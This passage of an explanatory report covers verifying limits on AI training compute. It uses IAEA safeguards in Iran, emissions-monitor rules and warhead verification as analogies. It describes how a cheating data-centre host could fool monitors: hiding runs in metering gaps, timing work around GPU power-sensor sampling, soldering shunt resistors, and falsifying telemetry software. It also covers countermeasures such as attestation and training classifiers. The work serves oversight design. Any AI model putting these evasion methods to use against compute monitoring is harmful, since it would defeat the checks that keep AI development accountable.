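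At that point, the agency might still have learned what happened during the missing period, if the cameras kept working and Iran eventually handed over complete recordings. But cameras need maintenance and space to store new images. In September 2021, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had not responded to requests for access to the equipment. In the statement quoted by Crisis Group, he said the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen significantly further.

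In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the nuclear deal, so from then on there were no recordings to hand over. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water (used in some reactors) and uranium ore concentrate, and will not be able to restore that continuity.

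The agency could still do much of its ordinary work, including visiting the declared enrichment plants, where inspectors knew of more than 20,000 installed centrifuges shortly before the war of June 2025. But that count didn't show how many other centrifuges the workshops had made since February 2021. A chip inspector would have the same problem after counting 20,000 chips in a data hall without knowing how many the company had bought.

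Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency had lost access to the uranium as well as the workshops.

The IAEA's last estimate shows how well a short gap can be filled. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, based on Iran's reports, earlier inspections and the plants' past operation. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, the material closest to weapons grade. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material. The other 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so even a large error in that part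 would not have mattered much. The full 440.9 kg could contain more than ten significant quantities.

No comparable estimate exists for later dates. In September 2025, the IAEA wrote that it could no longer quantify Iran's stock with the same confidence or determine where it was. By June 2026, the IAEA could provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or location. The June 2025 figure is still accurate as an estimate for that day, but each month without inspections makes it less useful as a description of what Iran has now.

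| | Last verified | What a new inspection could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | May–June 2025 | How much is there now, if inspectors can reach it all |
| Centrifuges in the declared enrichment plants | May–June 2025 | How many machines remain there |
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 | How many machines Iran shows, but not how many it made |
| Ore concentrate and heavy water | February 2021 for the agency's access to production | What stocks remain, but not everything Iran produced |
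| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | What is there now, with no earlier inspection for comparison |

The IAEA calls for urgent action on the uranium but says it won't be able to restore its knowledge of the centrifuges. Uranium can be weighed again, but a new measurement might not be enough, because inspectors would have to work out whether any missing material had been destroyed, buried under rubble or moved elsewhere.

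Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began. Because inspectors had never established a baseline there, the attacks did not interrupt any continuity of monitoring.

In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. By then, the agency considered its check of the uranium "long overdue", according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*. In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access, it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material.

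Satellite images supplied only a little of the missing information. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images gave inspectors a reason to ask for a visit but couldn't show whether the vehicles carried uranium. Iran did not grant access, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

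Damage from the June 2025 attacks on Iran explains only part of the missing information. The IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected, but in the period covered by its June 2026 report it inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stock, the number of centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped.

Two reports later, the agency still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes that confidential report, dated 13 November. Six days later, Western governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

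### How much a gap can hide

A verifier can't measure chip-hours after the fact, but it can recount the chips and calculate the most work they could have done during the gap:

hidden operations ≤ chips × peak rate × length of the gap

For six hours on the example cluster, this gives 20,000 × 10^15 × 21,600, or about 4.3×10^23 operations. That is 4% of the 10^25 threshold, so one such gap matters little by itself. But about 23 such gaps would be enough for a forbidden run, and they would total only 139 hours, or 6.4% of the quarter.

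A host can spread a secret run across several gaps in the metering. It can save the model when the meters come back on and continue from the saved copy at the next failure, even if that failure is in the next quarter. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps over the longest period in which a secret run would still be worth finishing, rather than start again from zero with each declaration.

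The limit depends on knowing how many chips were present. A recount after the gap could miss chips that the host brought in for those six hours and then removed. A separate camera at the loading bay would help detect this, as would seals on unused power connections, since the host would need somewhere to plug the chips in. The verifier also needs a reliable inventory from before the gap. Krawec describes a hardware inventory report, modelled on the itemised lists of material that nuclear plants submit, but considers its feasibility low for now because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

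The larger the cluster, the less sensor downtime a monitoring system can tolerate. With 200,000 chips, a six-hour gap could hide 4.3×10^24 operations, and three such gaps could hide more than the threshold. A meter that worked 99% of the time would be good enough for the example cluster, where the missing 1% could hide 1.6×10^24 operations. At the larger cluster, the missing 1% could hide 1.6×10^25.

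### Making missing data expensive

US regulators have long dealt with sensors whose owners might benefit from a failure. Power plants in the acid rain programme measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys and must hand over one allowance for each ton they emit. If hours without data counted as zero emissions, a plant could save money by letting its monitor break.

Part 75 of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the value that operators must enter for each hour without a valid reading. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is roughly the share of the past year's operating hours with valid readings. If the gap is short and availability is high, the operator enters the average of the readings immediately before and after the gap. Longer gaps and lower availability require higher values, usually taken from the last 720 hours of valid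 readings.

To illustrate the rules, suppose a plant's monitor shows 200 parts per million before and after the gap. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of readings don't exceed) was 260, the 95th percentile was 280 and the maximum was 320. The plant could emit at most 900.

| Monitor availability | Value for a 6-hour gap | Value for a 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|
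| 95% or more | 200 | 260 |
| 90% to 95% | 200 | 280 |
| 80% to 90% | 320 | 320 |
| Below 80% | 900 | 900 |

The higher values are meant to count the uncertainty against the operator, not to be the best estimate of what came out of the chimney. This gives the operator a reason to maintain the monitor and repair it quickly, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke it on purpose.

The middle steps would not work against undeclared computation. A power plant's past readings include plenty of sulphur dioxide, so substituting a high percentile for missing readings counts against the plant. But if a host has successfully hidden its cheating, its record shows no undeclared operations in any hour, so the average, the 95th percentile and the maximum are all zero. Only the last step, which assumes the equipment did as much undeclared computation as it could, would penalise the host.

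The percentiles could be useful for a different rule, such as a cap on all the computation a cluster performs. Past readings would then include the declared work, and the verifier could fill a gap with the reading from one of the busiest hours of the previous month.

### Three ways to count the missing hours

Suppose the meters on the example cluster fail 24 times in a quarter, for six hours each time. The outcome depends on how the agreement treats those 144 hours:

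| Rule | Undeclared operations counted | What the host gains from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gaps | 0 | Running secret work whenever the meters are off |
| Assume they resemble the hours around them | 0, if those hours fit the declaration | Behaving well just before and after each failure |
| Assume full undeclared use | 1.04×10^25 | Keeping the meters on and installing backups |

Ignoring gaps in the record is the worst rule, because the host loses nothing by letting the meters fail. Extrapolation is better for ordinary bookkeeping and probably gives the most accurate figure if the failures are random. The IAEA used a similar method for the last 8 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. But extrapolation offers almost no protection if the host can influence when the meters fail, because the host can also choose what they record before and after a failure.

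Assuming full use removes this advantage, but it is harsh on an honest host. After 24 six-hour failures, the host would be counted as over the threshold even if its chips had done only declared work. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, three failures would be enough. A verifier that owns the instruments could also cause this by maintaining them badly, whether deliberately or not.

Other evidence should therefore reduce the amount counted. Suppose the host has saved copies of its model from the beginning and end of a six-hour gap, and a re-run of the work between them confirms that the cluster performed the declared operations at 40% of its peak rate. That leaves at most 60% of the capacity unaccounted for, or 2.6×10^23 operations. The host would then need 39 such gaps, rather than 24, to pass the threshold. An intact seal on the breakers would reduce the amount counted to zero.

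A workable rule might combine full counting with an agreed allowance. If the two sides set the allowance at half the threshold, the example cluster could have 69 hours a quarter without usable readings, about 3% of the time. A cluster ten times as large could have only seven hours. The allowance has to be a number of operations because a fixed percentage would let the largest clusters hide the most. Gaps from earlier quarters also have to count against the allowance, or a host could use most of it each quarter to continue the same long run.

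This rule would give the host a good reason to install spare meters, and the host could weigh their price against using up the allowance. Failures caused by a defect in the verifier's equipment should probably not count in full against the allowance. Exceeding it would lead to extra checks but would not establish that the host had cheated.

### Sensors that miss time while working

A sensor can also leave gaps without appearing to fail. Yang, Adamek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and found that the built-in power sensors of the A100 and H100 sampled only 25% of the running time. On the A100, the sensor gave a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged the power over only 25 milliseconds.

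For honest workloads, errors in individual readings may not matter much over a long period. The sensor takes 36,000 readings an hour, and if the workload's timing is unrelated to the sensor's, the readings that are too high and too low will mostly balance out. Errors are more of a problem for short jobs and for jobs that repeat at nearly the same interval as the readings.

A dishonest host could try to create such a pattern by leaving the chips idle for the 25 milliseconds that the sensor measures and running secret work in the other 75. During the 15 days of cooling repairs, chips that appeared idle could then perform up to 1.9×10^25 operations at full speed, or 7.8×10^24 at 40% utilisation. The power formula's much lower limits for idle chips depend on the meter measuring all the energy.

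This would be difficult on a large cluster. Chips in a training run regularly wait for each other's results, so the host would need to find the right moment for every sensor while keeping thousands of chips in step. But the verifier couldn't treat this difficulty as a guarantee, especially if the host could practise on its own chips beforehand.

The 25% figure is a few years old and applies to particular chips and readings. Nvidia's documentation describes the standard power reading on most chips since the A100's generation, though not on the A100 itself, as an average over one second, but the sensor may measure for only part of that second. A verifier would need to test each newer chip model, such as those in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and repeat the test when the software changes. It could run short bursts of work, shift their timing by a few milliseconds, and compare the chip's readings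 with an external meter's. If the chip's readings change with the timing and the external meter's don't, the chip's sensor is missing part of the work.

Partial coverage would be much less of a problem if the host couldn't predict when measurements would happen. If a sensor took one 25-millisecond measurement at a random moment in each 100-millisecond interval, it would almost certainly detect a chip that worked for three-quarters of every interval within a second. An external meter that keeps a running total of energy use would avoid the gaps, although it would also count the energy used by other parts of the server.

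## Relying on data and equipment supplied by the host

A meter can run all quarter without interruption and still record the wrong figure if someone has altered it. How much a verifier can trust a reading therefore depends on who built the meter, who has physical access to it, and whose software transmits the result.

The verifier can get evidence in three ways. The host may report figures from its own records, or it may let the verifier read one of the host's instruments. The verifier may also bring its own instrument, once the host has examined it and agreed to let it in.

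| Source of the evidence | Example | What the host must do to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Data the host reports | Job log for the quarter | Write a different number |
| Host's instrument, read by the verifier | The building's electricity meter | Alter the meter, its wiring or its settings |
| Verifier's instrument, approved by the host | A sealed meter on a row of chips | Get past the seal without leaving a trace |

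Chip telemetry counts as data reported by the host unless something protects the readings on their way to the verifier. It is easily misclassified as evidence from a host-owned instrument because the host owns the sensors on the chip, but the readings also pass through software that the host runs.

### Authentication and certification

Authentication assures the verifier that an instrument is genuine and that nobody has changed its data. Certification assures the host that the instrument is safe to have on site and reveals only what the two sides have agreed.

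The host has good reason to worry about leaks. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a $3 magnetic sensor held near a graphics chip's power cable could be used to work out the structure of the neural network running on the chip. A verifier measuring power would put its sensor in almost the same place.

When one side checks an instrument on its own, the other side can no longer trust it. Suppose the verifier delivers a sealed power meter for a row of 500 chips. To certify it, the host's engineers want to open it, look for a hidden transmitter and test it for a week. After that week, the verifier no longer knows that this is the meter it delivered. If the verifier takes the meter back to its own laboratory to check, the host has to repeat its inspection.

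The two sides can ease the conflict by assembling the meter together, or by making it so simple that neither side can hide much in it. They can also limit what it releases, since an hourly energy total reveals far less about a model than a signal sampled thousands of times a second. Arms-control researchers have gone further with information barriers, which measure something secret and release only an agreed result.

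### How nuclear inspectors share equipment with operators

Duplicating every instrument in a large nuclear plant would be expensive and get in the operator's way. The IAEA therefore uses some equipment jointly with operators, states or regional inspectorates, on condition that it can still reach its own conclusions.

At a uranium facility, for example, the operator weighs cylinders for its own accounts, and inspectors want the same readings. A small sealed unit beside the scale can add a digital signature to each reading, which reveals any later change. The signature can't reveal changes made before the signal reaches the unit, so inspectors also protect the cable between the scale and the unit with seals or a conduit that nobody can open unnoticed.

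The scale itself may still be wrong. Inspectors can test it with their own reference weights, at a time the operator doesn't choose. They can also reweigh a few cylinders on separate equipment. Reweighing catches a scale rigged to read correctly during calibration and incorrectly afterwards, provided the operator can't predict which cylinders the inspectors will pick.

Random choice helps with the equipment as well as the cylinders. If the operator supplies several identical units, the inspectors can choose at random which to install and which to take apart in a laboratory, so the operator can't reserve an altered unit for the plant and an unaltered one for the laboratory.

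The same method works for meters in a data centre. Suppose the example cluster has 40 rows of 500 chips, with one meter per row. The host supplies 48 meters, and the verifier picks eight at random to take apart. At 40% utilisation, a secret run of 10^25 operations over the quarter needs about 3,200 chips, so the host would have to alter seven meters to hide it. The verifier has a 75% chance of picking at least one of the seven. If the host supplies 55 meters and the verifier takes 15 apart, the chance is 91%.

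This is practical because meters are cheap enough to destroy. However, the calculation assumes that the laboratory can recognise an altered meter. Alterations are much easier to spot in a coil of wire and a simple circuit than in an advanced chip.

### How far host data can raise confidence

The general rule is that host data may raise the verifier's confidence only as far as something outside the host's control checks it.

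Probability theory explains why. A piece of evidence should change the odds that the host is honest by this factor:

(chance of seeing the evidence if the host is honest) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the host is cheating)

If the host can write whatever it likes in the job log, a cheating host is almost certain to supply a clean one, as is an honest host. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one, and a clean log does not meaningfully change the odds that the host is cheating. Nor would more clean readings from the same source, however many there are.

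Suppose the host files a daily energy total for 90 days. A sealed meter that the verifier trusts also records each day's energy use, but to protect the host's secrets, the agreement lets the verifier open only 12 days of its records, chosen at random after the host has filed. If the host falsified 15 of the 90 totals, the 12 days have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, so the host would pass 10% of the time. An honest host always passes if the meters are accurate. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the host is honest by ten, for example from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1.

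The verifier has looked at only 13% of the days, yet it is now more confident in all 90 totals. Host data can be very useful because detailed figures filed in advance give the verifier more statements to test.

The rule applies only to data that favour the host. If a host's log shows a training run that the host did not declare, the verifier can take the log seriously without an outside check, since a cheating host is very unlikely to have invented it.

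### The path of one power reading

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, provides an example of how a reading travels. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data about its chips to a service that Nvidia operates. According to the documentation for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence agent*, the program exports the data from a local database. Here is the path from the chip to an outside verifier:

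| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Circuits measure current and voltage | The manufacturer designs it, but the host can reach it |
| Firmware, the software built into the chip | It averages the measurements and stores a result | The manufacturer |
| Driver, which connects the chip to the server's operating system | It fetches the result | The manufacturer writes it, but the host runs the server |
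| Agent and local database | They keep the reading and send it on | The host |
| Network | It carries the reading out of the building | The host |
| Cloud service | It stores the reading and produces reports | The manufacturer |

The verifier doesn't control the driver, the agent or the database, so a host with administrator rights could alter the reading in any of them. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, which lets customers check that it doesn't collect more than it should. This helps with certification but not with authentication, because the host could also use the code to build a version that sends false readings. Encrypting the connection would protect the data from outsiders but not from the host, which sends it.

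The host could also interfere with the sensor. Owners of gaming cards sometimes solder a second resistor across the one that senses current, so that the card will draw more power than its limit allows. If the two resistors are equal, the card reports half its real current and power. Every program that uses the sensor's readings could then work correctly and still pass on the wrong number. Modules for data centres may be harder to modify, but the host has them for years and so has time to try.

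Some readings are also less informative than their names suggest. In Nvidia's standard management tools, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, whereas the compute balance needs the share of peak operations. A chip can show 100% while it waits for memory most of the time, so even an unfalsified reading wouldn't show how much work the chip did.

### What secure boot and attestation can establish

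Chips have security features that protect parts of this path. These features depend on a small startup program that nobody can change and a private key for making digital signatures, both of which the manufacturer puts into the chip.

In secure boot, the first program that runs when the chip is switched on checks the firmware's signature and loads the firmware only if the manufacturer signed it. The firmware can then check the next piece of software in the same way. If this works, the host can't replace the firmware with a version that under-reports power.

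Attestation lets an outsider confirm what a chip has loaded. In Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, an agent requests measurements of the chip's software and configuration, and the chip signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

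Even here, the evidence passes through the host's machine. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the driver on the server holding the chip supplies the chip's evidence. But a signature greatly reduces the risk of tampering, because the host can't change the evidence without invalidating the signature, though it can still withhold it. To stop the host from submitting old evidence, the verifier can send a fresh random number that the chip has to include.

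A passing attestation shows that a chip with a valid key has loaded approved software. It doesn't show that the power sensor is accurate or that the chip was used for declared work during the quarter. It also doesn't show where the chip is, because a host could forward the attestation request to a genuine chip in another building. People with physical access to the hardware have also defeated commercial attestation.

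Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption to shield a job from the owner of the machine. A hospital could rent chips this way without letting the cloud company see patient data. A verifier could likewise run its own checking program on the host's machine, and the host could neither read nor change it. But the program can only provide evidence about what happens inside its protected area. Confidential computing can also make declarations harder, since a cloud company can't truthfully declare what its customers compute if it can't see their work.

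### Protecting the reading itself

Ordinary attestation covers the software, but power and temperature readings may still reach the agent unsigned. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) discusses protecting the readings with a tamper-resistant way to read the chip's counters, an authenticated channel for the readings, and secure boot for the monitoring software.

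In a design of this kind, the firmware could number and sign each reading before the driver receives it. The driver, agent and network could still delay or drop readings, but a gap in the numbering would reveal any that were missing, and the verifier could count them against the host's allowance for missing data. If each chip signed one reading every second, the example cluster would produce 1.7 billion signatures a day. Each chip could instead combine a minute's readings into one fingerprint and sign that, which would reduce the total to 28.8 million.

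The verifier would have to trust far fewer things than before, but those that remain (the sensor, the firmware and the manufacturer's key) are the hardest to inspect.

Timing offers some evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip's own reports. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that would remain useful even if the host is untrusted. They give the chip tasks and observe how quickly it completes them and whether the data is in the chip's own memory, rather than reading counters.

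A verifier could use the speed of a chip's memory to detect a secret model. By a rough calculation, an H100 can read 70 GB of its 80 GB of fast memory in about 0.02 seconds, while fetching the same amount from the server over the usual connection takes more than a second. The verifier could send a random number, require the chip to fill 70 GB with values calculated from it, and then ask for a fingerprint of those values, read in an unpredictable order. If a secret model occupied most of the memory, the test data wouldn't fit, so the chip would have to fetch some of it from the server and would answer late.

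Each test covers only the moment when it is run, so the verifier would have to test often and without warning. The verifier would also have to test all the chips at once, or an idle chip could respond in place of a busy one. On a working cluster, this would interrupt legitimate jobs too. Testing would be easier during idle time, such as the 15 days of cooling repairs, when the host would have no declared job to interrupt. The chips would still have to be switched on and briefly cooled for each test.

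Cankaya's draft includes challenges to chip memory as an optional second source of evidence.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Of the tools companies already use on a large scale, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest to chip telemetry for verification, although Nvidia built it mainly for maintenance. It reports power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, faults and the state of connections between chips. It also lists the chips and checks that their software versions match. In its original announcement, Nvidia described it as an optional service that customers install themselves, and said the software could read data but not change how a chip operates.

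On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that rent out computing power on its chips. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, five times the number in the example cluster. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

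Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusal are also unknown.

The chip generation matters because Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the example cluster used H100s, which are Hopper chips, Nvidia could receive their readings but couldn't use the service's attestation to check them, so everything in the dashboard would depend on the host's software.

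Coverage is another weakness. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the dashboard displays the machines whose chips the customer has enrolled. A smuggler would not enroll the chips it had moved. An auditor would have to compare the dashboard with sales records to notice the missing chips, and then find out where they went.

This comparison can't rely on cooperation, because a customer that resists a visit could also leave chips out of the software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had learned that a customer, Megaspeed, didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen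 Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

So the requirement is useful mainly against careless record-keeping and simple diversion. It would give the bureau a list to sample from during inspections, and a visit could disprove a customer's false location report. But nothing Nvidia has announced would reveal what a correctly located chip had computed, or for whom.

### China's questions about tracking and back doors

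A country that imports the chips may see the same features as a security risk. On 31 July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia whether the H20 chip it sold in China contained functions that could track the chip's location or shut it down remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported the inquiry from an unofficial translation.

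Within days, Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of building such functions. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could use such features and that no secret back door could be good.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict that statement, because customers install the agent knowingly and can read its code, whereas a back door would work without their knowledge. But the service went from optional to compulsory for one group of customers in about a year, so a Chinese buyer might reasonably expect other features to become compulsory too.

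The underlying problem in the dispute is that China can't easily confirm that a complicated American chip lacks a hidden function, and Nvidia can't easily prove it. Attestation worsens the imbalance because its signatures trace back to a key that an American company controls. The US government could accept those signatures as decent evidence about a chip in Singapore, but China would have little reason to accept them for a chip in Texas, since American law might compel the company to help the host. An American verifier would have the same objection to Chinese-made chips in a Chinese data centre.

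### Should the chips be witnesses at all?

Researchers disagree about whether rival states should try to solve this problem or design around it.

Those who want to solve it point out that the chip is the best source of information. It could count its own operations and record their number format, which an outside power meter can't do. Even one trustworthy reading would help a great deal. For instance, the verifier needs a clock reading before a re-run of the declared work can tighten the power meter's limit on hidden computation, and the chip could provide a signed one.

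O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that hardware could support verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used and of the cluster's configuration or location. They think this could make AI development more transparent while protecting trade secrets, but that it needs much more research. Baker and colleagues expect that features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error of all the routes they examine, but they list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for this route.

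*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to reduce reliance on suppliers. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip, monitor how the host uses the chip, and check that use against agreed rules. A protective enclosure around both would resist tampering. The design would be open source, so that each state could examine it before trusting it.

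A published chip design is only part of the evidence, because someone must also show that the factory built the chip to that design and added nothing. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip against the published description as an open research problem.

Cankaya doubts that a scan could show whether a chip has been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of dopants, the trace impurities that make its transistors work. This leaves the layout unchanged and adds no circuits, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent about 30 years trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, in Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the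 absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers stop pursuing general-purpose processors or AI chips that both sides trust. In the draft design, each side uses its own processors and treats the other's as hostile. The only components both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones without logic, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that sends identical copies of a light signal in two directions.

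Suppose the verifier's device inside the data centre has to send out a result calculated from the host's secret data. The exchange would go like this:

1. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the device sends. The host calculates the result itself and checks that the device has sent nothing more.
2. The host's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, possibly with a random delay. This removes messages that the device might have hidden in the colour or timing of the light.
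3. Another splitter returns a copy of the cleaned signal to the verifier's device, which checks that the host hasn't changed the result.

This avoids the conflict between authentication and certification. The host never has to open the verifier's device, because it can see everything the device outputs. The verifier can trust the device because the verifier built it, although somebody has to guard it against physical tampering throughout its life.

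A malicious device could still leak a little information by sending a wrong result. This would stop the exchange and give the verifier one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the host's data. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Ten faults a quarter would leak about ten bits, while the weights of a large model can take up more than a trillion bits.

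The method works best for exact digital results. Power readings are harder, because two good meters never give exactly the same reading. The host would have to accept small differences, and a meter built to leak information could hide a message in them. Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the device's messages for a similar reason, and both sides instead record when each message arrives. For a power meter, the two sides could agree to round readings coarsely enough that their own meters normally give the same number.

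The strength of Cankaya's argument depends largely on who the verifier is. A regulator checking companies in its own country can inspect the manufacturer, punish it for lying, and probably accept its attestations for many purposes. No manufacturer is trusted in this way between the United States and China, so the case for separate devices is much stronger there. Separate devices also have a practical advantage, since Cankaya wants them to take weeks or months to deploy and to add less than 10% to the cost of the chips, whereas a new generation of trusted chips would take years to design and install.

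But most states would struggle to supply separate devices of their own. Cankaya says each side should distrust any processor that it didn't make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Few countries can make their own processors, so the rest would have to borrow a larger power's devices and trust its factories.

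## Telling from chip and power signals whether declared work is running

A verifier with trustworthy readings still has to work out what the chips were doing. A host could hide a lot of work within its total energy use, but moment-to-moment changes in power reveal more. A chip training a model repeats the same cycle of steps for weeks, whereas a chip serving customers varies its activity with their requests. In 2026, several teams tested whether these patterns can expose undeclared work, including work that a host tries to disguise.

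### "Is this training?" and "Is this the declared work?"

A classifier estimates whether a chip is training a model. Researchers fit it to labelled recordings of training and of other work, and it then labels new signals. A verifier can instead compare the signal with a reference recording of the declared work and raise an alarm when the two don't match. The methods should give different results for some kinds of work:

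| What the chip is doing | Classifier that looks for training | Comparison with declared inference and idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inference | No alarm | No alarm |
| Hidden training | Alarm | Alarm |
| Undeclared weather simulation | No alarm | Alarm |
| Declared training | Alarm | Alarm, unless the reference includes it |

The example cluster's host declared 50 days of training, 25 days of customer service and 15 days of repairs. A classifier would flag all 50 training days whether or not the run was the declared one, so it would be useful only for the other 40 days. Comparison with reference recordings could in principle cover all 90 days, but the verifier would need a recording of everything on the declaration.

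### Attribute and template checks on warheads

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar choice. US-Russian agreements mostly count missiles, submarines and bombers, and attribute a number of warheads to each. If a future treaty limited total warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead without learning its secret design. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, review the systems laboratories have developed for this. Their conference paper, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, compares the two main approaches.

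An attribute check tests whether an object has properties that a warhead should have. Russian scientists, with support from American laboratories, built a system that checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The host and the inspectors agree on thresholds like these in advance, so the exact amounts can stay secret. The check is difficult partly because inspectors have to interpret radiation from an object without fully knowing how it is built. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) assesses how well different instruments work despite this.

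A template check compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead of the same type. Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System uses a recording of only 16 numbers, each for one range of gamma-ray energies, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Staff at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas have used an earlier system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers.

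Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty under which inspectors measure many items of one type, and attributes suit a mixture of types with similar features. Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. But someone has to store the secret reference data safely, and the inspectors need to know that the reference warhead, sometimes called the "golden warhead", is genuine. If the host supplies a fake, every later copy of it will pass. One proposed remedy is to pick the reference at random from the warheads on deployed missiles, because a dummy there would weaken the host's own forces.

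Even a genuine reference isn't conclusive. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH describes a study in which Christopher Fichtlscherer and Moritz Kütt analysed possible hoax objects that could deceive certain verification technologies.

A classifier resembles an attribute check on a warhead, except that a cheating host has to remove the attributes of training from its signal, whereas a cheating state has to build an object that has the agreed attributes. A reference recording corresponds to a template, and with both, the verifier needs to know whether the original was genuine.

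### What training looks like from outside

In training, a chip updates the weights after the forward and backward passes. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it draws less power than those passes. Inference needs only the forward pass, which runs in two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt and does a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and is limited mainly by how fast it can read its memory.

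No single measurement reliably separates training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100-class chip. In 101 of them, the amount of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory was within the range typical of training. They therefore built a classifier that also uses changes over time.

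### Classifiers on single machines

The classifier uses nine counters that the chips themselves report: utilisation, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other activities such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

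They divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. On runs left out of the fitting, the forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. At that false-alarm rate, a verifier checking one chip every 30 seconds would get about 88 false flags a day from that chip alone, and the example cluster has 20,000 chips. The real number could be much higher or lower, depending on what the host runs.

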